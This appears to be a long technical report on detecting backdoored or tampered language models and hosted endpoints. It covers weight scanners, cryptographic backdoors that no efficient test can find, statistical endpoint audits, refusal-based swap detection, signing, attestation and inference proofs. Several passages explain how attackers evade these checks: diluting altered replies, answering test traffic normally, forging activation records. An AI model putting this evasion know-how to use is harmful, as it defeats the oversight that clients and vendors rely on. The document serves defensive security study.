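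The scanner then looks for three signs. A real trigger changes the model's output, usually makes the output more predictable, and causes the model to process the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. The scanner does not need to find the exact trigger, because part of it often works. In the smallest model the researchers tested this way, a single token from a five-token trigger worked about half the time. Similarly, the word "antique" alone might sometimes improve an applicant's credit score, which would give the bank more chances to notice.

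The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models whose backdoors produced a fixed reply, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). These are good results, though 13 models are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 20%. The models had at most 14 billion weights. The scanner was less reliable when the backdoor made the model write insecure code, which can take many forms. A backdoor that slightly skewed a credit model's scores would probably also be hard to detect.

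A trigger is also harder to find when it is a topic rather than a phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor responded to an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. To test the idea behind Microsoft's scanner, the researchers let the model write freely 512 times, and only one of the results was related to the backdoor. Their own method, which compares two models' internal activity, did make that result stand out.

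Other new scanners have similar limits. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) identified part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors without running the models. But the models were small, and the method's overall ranking no longer put the trigger first in eight models trained to evade detection. The scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) identified four of five backdoored models but also labelled all 17 clean ones "suspicious".

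All these scanners need the model's files. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) confirms that its scanner does not work on models that users can reach only through an endpoint. The vendor and anyone who downloads an open model can run such a scan, but a client of a closed hosted model can't.

A client can still watch what its own agents do. In *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains*, Sanna (2025) trained detectors on records of agent activity, using details such as how long each step took, which tools the agent used and how much data it handled. The records came from six commercial and open models, and half the records showed an agent under attack.

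A detector tested on the same model it was trained on was right 92.7% of the time. On a different model, its accuracy fell to 49.2%, no better than chance, mainly because normal timing varies greatly between models. When Sanna trained a detector on all six models and gave it the identity of the model being monitored, accuracy recovered to 90.6%.

However, if one run in 10,000 were corrupted, and the detector missed corrupted runs at the same rate as it flagged clean ones, only about one alarm in 1,000 would be real. The attacks were simulated, using malicious examples in the prompt or tampered tools. Sanna did not study altered weights, so the figures do not measure how well such a detector would catch a backdoor planted in training.

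Pallakonda and colleagues tested a monitor on the actions their backdoored agents had learned to take. It checked each action before the agent carried it out, blocked every attempt to send credentials and wrongly blocked 1.73% of legitimate actions. All the malicious attempts were identical, so the test does not show how the monitor would handle a variety of attacks. Such a monitor would not help the bank with the credit model, because returning a score is what that model is supposed to do.

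### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Better scanners may not solve the whole problem. Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under two different sets of assumptions, that no efficient program can distinguish a model with certain backdoors from a clean one.

In the first, the investigator can only send inputs to the model and read its answers. The attacker adds a checker to the model that tests whether a small part of each input is a valid digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check with a public key. Normally that part is not a valid signature, and the original model answers. If it is valid, the checker outputs the attacker's answer instead.

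The investigator would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the two models differ. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most modern cryptography relies on the same assumption. The method works on any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories), but someone who can inspect the model's code may well spot the signature checker.

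In the second version, the investigator can see everything, including the weights and the training data. This proof covers much simpler models, such as:

$$h(x)=\operatorname{sgn}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{m}w_i\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big)\Big)$$

Here $x$ is the loan application as a list of numbers, and the sign of the total decides whether the applicant gets the loan. The lists $g_i$ and the shifts $b_i$ are random numbers, and training changes only the $w_i$.

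The attacker replaces the random $g_i$ with numbers that look random but share a hidden pattern. Adding a secret key to the application then reverses the sign of every cosine and so of the total, which turns a refusal into an approval. The investigator could tell these numbers from truly random ones only by solving a problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe is infeasible to solve. The bank could check the training data and every training step and still miss the backdoor, unless it also checked where the random numbers came from.

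The second proof covers networks with one hidden layer of calculations. It does not extend to large language models, because they have many layers and training adjusts all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether this kind of backdoor could survive further training. The first kind can, because the attacker can build the model so that ordinary training has no effect on it.

Because language models read text, a digital signature used as a trigger would look like a string of random characters in the middle of a loan application. A bank could reject such applications without knowing anything about the backdoor.

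Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that poisoned data alone cannot produce a backdoor with this kind of protection. If a model can learn to recognise the trigger from labelled examples, a defender with the weights and an equal number of examples can learn to recognise it by repeating the training.

Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights agreed with the theory. The attacker and the defender both succeeded when the secret rule was simple, and both failed when it was cryptographically hard. But the defender must learn from examples of the trigger in use, and a bank that has never knowingly seen one can't do that.

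The proof doesn't apply to an attacker who writes the secret directly into the weights. Kaneko notes that other researchers built a backdoor this way in 2024. Someone who can only plant documents on the web can't do that, but an intruder who controls a vendor's model files could.

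## Testing a hosted model from the outside

Without the vendor's cooperation, a client of a closed hosted model can only send requests and study the replies. It cannot scan the model's weights for backdoors. Several of the 50 defences that Zhou and colleagues evaluated use cryptography or special hardware to protect customers against a provider, but customers cannot adopt any of these on their own.

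Black-box tests can show whether an endpoint matches a trusted copy of the model, or whether it still behaves as it did last week. They detect some kinds of alteration much better than others.

### The 2024 audit of Llama endpoints

In the summer of 2024, researchers at Stanford University tested 31 commercial endpoints run by nine companies. The companies said each endpoint served one of four Llama models, whose weights Meta publishes for anyone to download. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) found that 11 of the 31 gave replies that differed from those produced by Meta's weights.

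Hosts often quantise a model, which means storing its weights as less precise numbers to save memory, and some make mistakes in the settings that control how it picks words, so the differences are not evidence of attacks. Only two of the nine companies disclosed changes that could affect the replies. The search company Perplexity failed every test, and its version of one small Llama model differed from Meta's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model, did. Together AI, which one of the researchers co-founded, passed every test, but according to the paper the company did not see the results before publication.

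The figure of 11 in 31 is for mid-2024, and those endpoints may have changed since. The method is less dated, and later researchers have used it as a baseline.

### How to compare two sets of replies

The auditor sends the same prompts to the endpoint and to a trusted copy of the model, and collects several replies to each prompt. In the basic version of the test, the Stanford team asked both to continue 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages. The team collected 250 replies from the endpoint and 250 from the trusted copy, an average of ten per fragment from each, with a limit of 50 tokens per reply.

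The auditor then measures how alike any two replies to the same prompt are by counting the positions at which they have the same token. If $y$ and $y'$ are the two replies, call this count $k(y,y')$. The distance between the trusted model $P$ and the endpoint $Q$ is the maximum mean discrepancy:

$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q)=\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim P}\,[k(y,y')]+\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim Q}\,[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P,\;y'\sim Q}\,[k(y,y')]$$

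The distance is the average similarity of two replies from the trusted model, plus the average similarity of two replies from the endpoint, minus twice the average similarity of one reply from each. Suppose two replies from the same source match at 12 positions on average, but replies from different sources match at only 9. The distance is then 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. If both sources run the same model, all three averages should be equal and the distance should be close to zero.

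The distance between the two sets of replies will rarely be exactly zero, because the replies are partly random. To see how large a distance chance alone could produce, the auditor can pool the replies to each prompt, split them at random into two new groups and recalculate the distance. If only 10 of 1,000 such splits give a distance at least as large as the original, chance alone would produce a distance that large about 1% of the time.

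Each audit of a commercial endpoint cost less than a dollar, and three audits of the cheapest endpoint cost less than two cents in total. In trials with known alterations, such as quantisation, the test typically detected the change 77.4% of the time. It nearly always detected a completely different model, but detected swaps between some closely related Llama models only about three times in four.

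Gao and colleagues also trained one model further on computer code. After only 42 training steps, the test detected the change more than half the time, even though the prompts were about Wikipedia subjects. An attacker who changes a model's weights for one purpose may therefore alter its answers on unrelated subjects enough for a client to notice. A narrower edit might alter them less, and an attacker who rewrites selected replies at a gateway would leave the other replies unchanged.

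### When only some requests reach the altered model

The test becomes much weaker if normal replies are mixed in. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, replaced some of a large Llama model's replies with those from a quantised copy. When a fifth of the replies came from the copy, the test flagged the endpoint about as often as it would have flagged an honest one. On smaller models, the test detected the quantised copy less than 20% of the time even when every reply came from the copy, a much poorer result than the Stanford team's.

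The formula explains why mixing is so effective. If a share $q$ of the endpoint's replies comes from an altered model $A$ and the rest from the true model $P$, then

$$\mathrm{MMD}\big(P,\;(1-q)P+qA\big)=q^{2}\,\mathrm{MMD}(P,A)$$

If a fifth of the replies come from an altered copy, the distance is therefore only a twenty-fifth of what a full replacement would produce, and the auditor needs roughly 25 times as many replies to detect it. If an intruder had altered only one of 200 copies in memory, the auditor would need about 40,000 times as many, or ten million if 250 would have been enough to detect a full replacement. Few clients would send that many tests alone, though several could pool theirs.

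A newer test estimates the share of requests that a reseller has diverted to another model, instead of giving only a yes-or-no answer. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tried it on 16 models from ten families.

Cai and colleagues also tried simpler checks. Asking a model for its name failed once they added a system prompt saying it was Llama. Software trained to recognise each model's writing style did no better than chance at telling quantised copies from originals. Benchmarks were little better, and on one set of science questions a quantised Llama model scored 33% while the original scored 30%.

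A client might not mind if its checks fail to detect a quantised copy that answers nearly as well as the original. But the same checks could miss a malicious change that has an equally small effect on most answers.

### Token probabilities and differences between machines

Some vendors return the probability the model gave each token, along with the text. A client can learn much more from these probabilities than from the text alone. If a change lowers the probability of a word from 90% to 85%, the model will usually still choose that word, so a client who sees only the text might need hundreds of replies to notice.

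To use the probabilities, the client needs a trusted copy of the model for comparison. Cai and colleagues found that the same weights and prompt produced different probabilities when they changed the type of GPU or the software that ran the model. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and different machines may add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. Other customers' requests can also affect the result, because the vendor processes them in the same batch as the client's.

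These small differences can also change the text. The researchers set two small models to choose the most probable token every time, which should have removed the randomness. They sent 100 prompts to several commercial services and to their own copies, and the replies never matched exactly. If two words are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and every later word depends on that choice.

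A client therefore has to allow for some difference, and a subtle alteration within that allowance could go undetected. Many clients cannot use this method at all. In March 2025, neither Anthropic nor Amazon Bedrock returned token probabilities, and an outside client has no trusted copy of a closed model for comparison.

### Newer audits of unofficial resellers

The highest recent failure rate comes from resellers that offer access to well-known models without saying how they obtain it. Researchers and businesses use these resellers because the official services are expensive or unavailable in their country. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models at each of three such resellers between September and December 2025.

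One test of 24 endpoints used a fingerprinting tool, which sends a fixed set of questions and finds the known model whose replies are most similar. At 11 of the endpoints, the closest match was not the model the seller advertised. These sellers have a motive to cheat, so the result is weak evidence of how often an established vendor's endpoint fails. It does show how hard a failed test can be to interpret.

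Two of the resellers' versions of GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, an open model with nine billion weights. Yet their scores on a mathematics competition were only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5's. A model that small is unlikely to score that high, so probably either the tool named the wrong substitute or the resellers sent GLM-4-9B only some of the requests.

The fingerprint of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, matched at all three resellers, but accuracy on medical exam questions fell from 84% on Google's own service to about 37% at the resellers. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers used the real model but cut back its reasoning to save money. A hospital could have confirmed that it had the right model and still received wrong answers to more than half of questions like these.

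The researchers also built endpoints running known models to measure how often the tests were wrong. The fingerprinting tool wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions. The Stanford test wrongly flagged 4.67% and missed 18.67%.

### Watching one endpoint for changes

A client that has no trusted copy of the model can compare an endpoint's current behaviour with its earlier behaviour. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, found a way to do this that uses few tokens. It relies on prompts for which the model's two most likely first tokens are equally probable.

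Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's choices are. At a temperature of $\tau$, if one token's score is higher than the other's by $\delta$, the model picks it with probability

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\delta/\tau}}$$

When the scores are tied, $\delta$ is zero and the model picks each token half the time. Suppose someone alters the model and one score rises by 0.05. At a temperature of 1, the split becomes about 51 to 49, which a client would hardly notice. At a temperature of 0.01, it becomes more than 99 to 1, so the model almost always gives the same answer where it used to give two.

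To find such prompts, the client sends many very short inputs three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that produce more than one answer. This took fewer than 1,500 requests for most of the commercial endpoints the researchers tried. Each later check needs only five prompts, sent three times each. If the ties are exact, an unaltered model will give the same token all three times on all five prompts in only about one in 1,000 checks.

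The researchers estimated that checking a model every hour would cost about $2.20 a year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. In trials with small open models, their method gave a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one 90% of the time. The Stanford test did so 61% of the time at a similar cost, and 88% of the time at $67 a year. The new method was still fairly sensitive to a single step of extra training.

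Chauvin and colleagues then checked 53 commercial endpoints once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. They counted a change only if it lasted at least four days, which reduces false alarms but would also have excluded the 53-hour swap at Prime Intellect. A client looking for intruders would have to investigate shorter changes and accept more false alarms.

Like a comparison with the vendor's reference copy, this method cannot reveal a model that was already corrupt at the first check.

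### A worked example with refusals

The swap at Prime Intellect would have been much easier to detect. The original refused 98 of the 100 prompts in JailbreakBench and the substitute refused one. If a client sends one of these prompts and gets an answer, the evidence in favour of the substitute is

$$\frac{P(\text{answer}\mid\text{substitute})}{P(\text{answer}\mid\text{original})}=\frac{0.99}{0.02}\approx 50$$

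The answer is about 50 times as likely to come from the substitute as from the original. Two independent answers raise the ratio to about 2,450 to 1, and three raise it to about 121,000 to 1.

These figures are not the odds that a swap has happened, because swaps are rare. If the client put the chance of a swap on any given day at 1 in 10,000, that chance would rise to about 20% after two answers and about 92% after three. The calculation also considers only two possibilities and leaves out others, such as the vendor having released a more lenient version of the model.

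The answers also need to be independent of one another. The 2% is an average over 100 different prompts, and the original model may answer the same two every time, so sending one of those two repeatedly would prove nothing. A client should therefore choose varied prompts that it has already seen the model refuse several times. The client may need the vendor's permission, because repeated requests for dangerous information look like misuse.

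The strength of the evidence depends heavily on the choice of prompts. The original model answered 42 of the 240 HarmBench prompts, so an answer to one of those favours the substitute by only about 6 to 1. The evidence is also weaker if only some requests reach the substitute. If the replaced deployment handled a fifth of the endpoint's traffic, a JailbreakBench prompt would get an answer about 21% of the time, and one answer would favour a swap by about 11 to 1. The client would then probably need to send ten or twenty prompts to get two or three answers.

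This works only because refusal is the behaviour that changed. Suppose both models answer 90% of a set of science questions correctly. The likelihood ratio for a correct answer is then 0.9 to 0.9, or 1 to 1. It is still 1 to 1 after a thousand correct answers, so they give no evidence about which model is running.

Refusal tests would also fail to detect the chest-pain edit or the antique-barometer backdoor, because neither has to change how a model responds to harmful requests. The client has to guess what an attacker would want to change, then ask the model about it.

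### Questions with known answers

A bank can make a good guess, because it knows which of its decisions are worth corrupting. Its own records also contain suitable questions, so it does not have to wait for new frauds to learn that a model's miss rate has doubled from 3% to 6%. Every morning it can send the model 250 old payments that turned out to be fraudulent and count the misses. It should normally see seven or eight, or about 15 if the miss rate has doubled.

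Because the payments are the same every day, the count should vary less than with new payments, and staff can see which scores have changed. A hospital could do the same with old patient notes whose summaries its doctors have approved.

The idea is older than language models. In volunteer computing, strangers' computers work on small parts of a large calculation, and organisers can slip in tasks whose answers they already know. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Trusting What You Cannot See* that this reduced errors with little overhead. They also point out that behavioural tests of AI models find only the kinds of problem the tester knows to look for. If an attacker has made the fraud model treat one merchant as safe, the 250 old payments will reveal the change only if some of them went to that merchant.

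An attacker who can recognise test traffic can answer it normally and corrupt everything else, so tests should look like ordinary work.

Infrequent tests can miss short-lived changes. A daily test would have run at least twice during the Prime Intellect swap, but a weekly test would have had only about a one-in-three chance of running during it. Even a daily test could easily miss a change that lasts a few hours, like the Grok edit of May 2025. Zhang and colleagues recommend mixing a few test questions into normal traffic every day or every few thousand requests. They also advise researchers to save the raw replies, response times and token counts.

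### Comparing with a second vendor

Tests with known answers cover only old cases. To check new ones, a client can send the same live request to a second vendor and compare the decisions. This is an outside client's best chance of catching a backdoor, because the comparison includes the requests that contain the trigger. If one model gives the antique-barometer applicant the best possible score and another recommends refusal, that single disagreement is enough to prompt someone to investigate.

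A client of an open model such as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash can often find another company that hosts the same weights and compare the two hosts' outputs. It should compare decisions or scores rather than exact wording, since honest hosts rarely produce identical text. This comparison can expose tampering at one host, but not a backdoor in the published weights, because both hosts would be running the same weights.

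A different model avoids that problem but disagrees more often even without tampering. Suppose two fraud models normally disagree about 5% of payments, and tampering raises this to 6%. The bank would need to compare roughly 3,000 payments for an 80% chance of noticing, again with a 5% risk of false alarm. It would not need to know which payments were fraudulent, so a large bank could do this in minutes. However, sending every request to both models roughly doubles the cost and gives a second company access to customers' data. The bank also has to make sure the two vendors do not rely on the same host.

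### False alarms from legitimate updates

The vendor itself will have made most of the changes that a client detects. Chauvin and colleagues found eight changes. One matched an announcement by Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different Mistral model on 29 January. Two others may have been related to a similar redirection of a DeepSeek model. The researchers did not establish the cause of the remaining five.

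Eight changes at 53 endpoints in 23 days works out to between two and three per endpoint each year. A client that used ten such endpoints could expect about two real changes a month. A daily test with a 4.67% false positive rate would add about 17 false alarms a year for each endpoint.

An update can also make a client's saved replies obsolete shortly before a compromise. Riley (2026), in *DeepSeek releases updated V4.1-Flash model it says completes tasks faster*, reported a new version on 18 October, three weeks before the swap at Prime Intellect. A client whose host had just adopted the update could easily have attributed any odd behaviour in November to the new version.

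A client can repeat a failed test to rule out chance, then check for an announcement and ask the vendor what changed. It should keep the old replies as its baseline until the vendor has explained the change, though it still has to trust that explanation. If it replaced them with the new replies and an intruder had caused the change, every later test would compare the altered model with itself and pass.

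## Making the vendor prove which model answered

Several methods would let a vendor support its explanation of a change with evidence, so that clients need not simply trust it.

### Signatures on model files

The simplest evidence is a hash, a short code that a program calculates from a file. Changing even one of the model's weights changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same hash. A digital signature on the hash shows who vouched for the file.

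The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, maintains a common format for signing models. The signer lists the hash of every file in the model, including the weights, configuration and tokenizer, and signs the whole list (OpenSSF, 2025). The list would not normally include the system prompt, which the vendor or client adds later.

Mihai Maruseac, who leads OpenSSF's work on AI, described the group's progress on model signing in a July 2026 episode of its podcast, *What's in the SOSS?* Version 1.1 of the signing software came out around October 2025, and version 1.2 was due soon. Nvidia's signed models already use the format. Kaggle, a site for sharing models and data, has worked with the group to sign models at upload and verify them on its own systems.

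Most checks happen when somebody downloads a model. IBM's *Signature verification*, for example, gives users of IBM's Granite models a command that checks the signature and confirms that it came from a particular IBM account. Maruseac hopes that software will eventually check the signature every time it loads a model and stop if the check fails.

At Prime Intellect, a check only at download would have approved DeepSeek's original files and missed the abliterated copy that the intruder loaded later. A check at every load would have exposed the copy, because its hash could not match the original's. However, the intruder had administrative access and might have switched the check off. Clients never see the files, so they would have had to take the company's word that the check had run.

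A signature is also reliable only while the developer controls the signing key. An intruder at a company that hosts open models cannot sign as the developer, but an intruder at the developer might be able to sign an altered model with the real key. OpenSSF recommends Sigstore, a service that ties each signature to an online identity, so that signers have no long-lived key for a thief to copy. Someone with a stolen login could still sign, but the developer could notice the unplanned signature in Sigstore's public log.

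### Attestation

Unlike a signature, which identifies a file, attestation identifies what a machine is running. Suppose a bank wants a fraud model on an attested machine to check its payments. The vendor starts the model's software in a trusted execution environment, an area that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. The processor encrypts the area's memory with keys that the machine's operator never holds.

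The processor hashes the software as it loads, and this hash is called a measurement. The weights often load later from a separate disk, so the measured software has to check their hash before using them. The processor then uses a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer to sign a report containing the measurement, and the GPU signs its own report.

The bank's software verifies both signatures and checks that the measurement matches the value it expects. It sends the payment only if these checks pass, and encrypts it so that only the sealed area can read it. If an intruder has replaced the serving code, the measurement won't match and the bank will send nothing.

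If the bank can get the expected value only from the vendor, an intruder with enough control could change the software and the published value together. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which Zhou and colleagues describe, makes this harder by publishing its software images for outsiders to inspect. Google's Private AI Compute also uses attestation, but it checks machines against "internal reference values", according to Google as quoted in *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, an article by the technology company noze. Outsiders presumably cannot make that comparison themselves.

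NEAR AI's confidential mode also runs on protected hardware. Anthropic published a design with the security company Pattern Labs in June 2025, but called it an early sketch.

How much confidential computing slows the GPU depends heavily on the software. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that well-configured B200 chips did about 1% to 3% less total work, and 30% to 40% less with some standard software. The calculations themselves ran at full speed. Most of the avoidable delay came from encrypting each command to the GPU. In one test, sending about 181 commands separately made each step take 2.4 times as long, but bundling them reduced the slowdown to 4%.

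Results for the older H100 chip vary as well. Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found a 4% to 8% loss in total work. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports that individual users waited roughly 21% to 30% longer. Total work and waiting time are different measures, so a vendor could lose a little capacity while its clients noticed a larger delay.

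Attestation requires clients to trust the chip makers instead of the vendor, and researchers have found ways to extract secrets from protected environments. Nvidia also excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from what its H100 protection covers, according to noze. These weaknesses are less useful to a remote intruder than to a dishonest operator who can open the machine.

A flaw in the protected software, like the one the intruder exploited at NEAR AI, is more worrying. A measurement taken at launch would have remained correct throughout that break-in, because the bug was part of the genuine software.

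Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, also objects that this kind of attestation works only on certain GPUs, not on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. But Google's attested service does run on TPUs, so the objection applies more to particular products than to attestation in general.

### Recording a computation and auditing it later

Some models are too large to fit in one protected environment. Jin and colleagues propose AFTUNE, a system that runs such a model on ordinary GPUs and uses protected hardware only for audits.

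A language model processes text through a series of layers, each passing a list of numbers to the next. AFTUNE groups the layers into blocks. For each request, the provider saves the numbers that pass between blocks and sends the client hashes of them. The provider must also publish a hash of the model's weights in advance.

Later, the client picks a request and a block. A protected environment on the provider's side loads that block's weights and its saved input, and checks both against the hashes. It then repeats the calculation and compares the result with the saved output. The client learns only whether the check passed, so the weights stay secret. Because the client chooses after receiving the hashes, an intruder cannot know in advance which blocks to leave unaltered.

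On Llama 3.1 8B, with four layers per block, recording increased the response time by 4%, from 341 to 355 milliseconds, and used 0.84 megabytes per request. Across two language models and three block sizes, recording increased the response time by 4% to 15%, and verification took 6 to 27 seconds.

If an intruder has altered $k$ of a request's $N$ blocks and the client checks $n$ of them at random, the chance of catching the change is

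$$P=1-\binom{N-k}{n}\Big/\binom{N}{n}$$

Replacing the whole model changes every block, so checking one block in any affected request should expose it. An edit to one block is harder to catch. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, or eight blocks of four, so checking one random block would have a one-in-eight chance of finding the edit. Checking one random block in each of 20 affected requests would raise that chance to about 93%. But if only one of a vendor's 200 machines were altered, 100 random requests would have a 39% chance of including any from that machine.

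The researchers also used two known techniques to insert backdoors into four layers of Llama 3.1 8B. The edited blocks gave results far from the correct ones, so an audit of those blocks would have caught the changes made by either technique. The same system can audit a vendor that trains a model for a client and catch skipped training steps or poisoned examples that were not in the agreed data.

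The check has to allow for rounding differences between machines, so it might miss an attacker's changes if they are small enough. When the model used a common 16-bit number format, rounding differences were as large as some deliberate changes that altered its answer. Jin and colleagues therefore recommend at least 32-bit numbers for audited answers. Their default setting was 16-bit, so the 4% delay may not include the extra time needed for the higher precision.

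After a break-in, a bank that discovered a missed fraud could use the saved records to audit the request that had produced the wrong score. Records for a million requests would take up about 840 gigabytes, which is affordable. But the saved numbers can reveal a lot about the prompts, so keeping them would conflict with a promise of zero data retention.

### Rechecking the model's choice of words

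An audit that takes less computation gives the prompt and reply to a trusted copy of the model and checks whether the copy would have chosen the same words. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) makes this check precise by having the provider and the checker share a seed, a number from which both generate the same random numbers.

At each position, the model gives every possible token $i$ a score $\ell_i$. The software adds a random number $g_i$, multiplied by the temperature $T$, and picks the token with the highest total. If the client received token $t$ and the checker's copy picks $\hat t$, the gap between them is

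$$\delta=(\ell_{\hat t}+T g_{\hat t})-(\ell_t+T g_t)$$

The gap is zero when the two agree, as they did on more than 98% of tokens. If the vendor is honest, gaps tend to be small, because rounding rarely matters except in near-ties. Suppose the checker's totals are 14.2 for a fraud score of "91" and 6.1 for "19". If the bank received 19, the gap is 8.1, and rounding is a very unlikely explanation. The rest of the comparison is still valid after one different word, because the checker follows the words that the client actually received.

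With 300 tokens, the method distinguished a heavily quantised model from the original almost perfectly. Subtler changes typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. These tests averaged the gaps, and an average can hide one corrupted score among thousands of uncorrupted words. When the researchers made a model pick 1% of its tokens at random from the two most likely, the average did not reveal the change on one of the models. Scoring methods that emphasised large gaps worked much better.

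An older method, TOPLOC, compares the model's internal numbers instead of its words. The provider saves a compact record of the largest numbers, and the checker recalculates them. Karvonen and colleagues designed a version of this record that detected heavy quantisation from only two tokens.

However, such a record shows only that the true model could have processed the reply, not that it wrote it. An intruder could change 91 to 19, run the true model over the altered reply and save a valid record. A provider trying to save money would gain little from doing this, because it would still have to run the expensive model, but an intruder could run it on machines the victim pays for.

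Checking a reply with DiFR requires the weights, the full prompt and usually the seed, so an outside client cannot use it on a closed model, but the vendor can. A model often processes a finished reply three to five times as efficiently as it writes one, so rechecking 1% of replies would add about 0.2% to 0.3% to the vendor's computing. If the intruder did not control the checking machine, the checks could expose changes to the weights, memory or serving code without revealing anything to clients.

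Clients of open models can already run the check themselves. Setting the temperature to zero removes the randomness, so they do not need the seed. Karvonen and colleagues tried this on commercial hosts of Llama 3.1 8B.

### Why full proofs remain expensive

A cryptographic proof could let a client verify a reply without the weights, protected hardware or a trusted checker. To produce one, the vendor has to express the model's calculations as equations over whole numbers and commit to the intermediate results. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) puts the number of committed values at about 600 billion for 16,384 tokens and a model with 32 billion weights.

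Proving a 4,096-token sequence with Solberg's system took 92.5 seconds on one GPU and cost 6.4 cents. Its proofs generally take 41 to 50 times as long as the calculation. The vendor would also have to serve a whole-number version of the model, which picked the same next token as the usual version only 86.3% of the time. Each proof reveals a little about the weights, so the system currently suits only open models.

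FlashProve, a system from Anthropic, hides the weights and has handled a 400-billion-weight model. But by default it checks only one generated token per proof, according to Solberg.

Proving only part of the work takes less computation but can miss corruption. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, divided a 70-billion-weight model into 163 parts and proved five of them in 21 minutes. A single corrupt part among those open to random selection would have had only a 1.9% chance of being included in the proof. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that recording a commitment to a smaller model's whole run took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof, but its guarantee relies on weaker assumptions.

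Song's design covers closed weights and hidden system prompts. On a model with only 600 million weights, the proof took about 103 times as long as the reply, so Song suggests proving no more than 1% of replies. *IMMACULATE* (2026) also proves only selected requests, and measures how far the running model deviated from a published commitment.

Song designed the system mainly to catch providers that cut costs. At its default settings, it can accept a reply in which nearly half the tokens break the agreed rule for choosing them. An intruder who ran the full calculation and then changed one fraud score could easily pass the check.

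### Which method catches which change

The table assumes that the vendor has adopted the method and that an audit includes an affected request.

| Alteration | Signed files | Attestation | AFTUNE audit | DiFR recheck | Full proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced model file | Yes, if the machine checks at loading | Yes, if the measured software checks the weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Changed system prompt | No | Only if the measurement covers the prompt | Only if the auditor knows the correct prompt | Only if the checker knows the correct prompt | Only if the vendor has committed to the prompt |
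| Altered memory | No | Blocks most outside tampering, but not an intruder inside the protected software | Yes, if the effect exceeds rounding | Yes, if the choice of words changes enough | Yes |
| Dishonest gateway | No | Yes, if encryption extends past the gateway | Yes, if the client compares its own prompt and reply | Yes, if the client supplies its own prompt and reply | Yes, if the client checks its own prompt and reply |
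| Backdoor in the signed weights | No | No | No | No | No |

Attestation should make it much harder for a management controller to rewrite a running model, as one did in Eclypsium's demonstration, and should let clients check that the memory protections are on. Asad and Grunseid measured only the speed of these protections, not whether they withstand attack.

A client that encrypts requests all the way to the model protects itself against a dishonest gateway but loses the gateway functions that depend on reading those requests.

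System prompts are easier to protect than they appear in the table. A vendor that wants to keep its prompt secret can publish a hash of it, which would not reveal the wording. If the hash in an attested report or an audit differed from the published one, clients would know that somebody had changed the prompt. This check would have exposed the unauthorised edit to Grok's system prompt in May 2025 even if nobody had noticed the strange replies.

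None of the methods would catch a backdoor planted before signing, but OpenSSF's planned version 2 would help investigate one. It would combine the signature with other signed statements about a model, such as which earlier model it came from. Maruseac also wants developers to record the data used in training. If somebody later found poisoned documents in a dataset, a vendor could use those records to list every model trained on it.

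## A simulation of an AI vendor compromise spreading through banks

Every detection method can miss something, so the damage an undetected compromise could do matters. *Cyber-Financial Contagion* (Leytes, 2026) tries to estimate that damage for banks by simulating an attack on an AI vendor and its spread through an invented banking system. The worst cases cost trillions of dollars. Leytes works at NICE Actimize, which sells software for detecting financial crime and so has a commercial interest in how regulators treat AI vendors.

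### The invented banking system

The system has 60 AI vendors and 220 banks. Thirteen are large global banks with average assets of $2,341 billion, 75 are regional banks, and 132 are small community banks. Vendors and banks are connected by 2,476 links, so the average bank uses about 11 vendors. The largest vendor serves 194 of the 220 banks, while the median vendor serves 32. Another 1,400 links represent money that banks have at stake with one another.

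Leytes drew all of these from random distributions chosen to resemble real markets, and did not fit them to any country or company. Leytes warns that none of the paper's numbers "should be read as a forecast for a real institution".

### How the damage spreads

The simulation runs for 25 to 30 days, and each day has three steps.

First, the compromise spreads among vendors. If a clean vendor shares at least one bank with each of $m$ compromised vendors, its chance of being compromised that day is

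$$1-(1-\alpha)^m,\qquad \alpha=0.10$$

With five compromised neighbours, the chance is 41%. Each compromised vendor has an 18% chance per day of recovering, after which it is immune.

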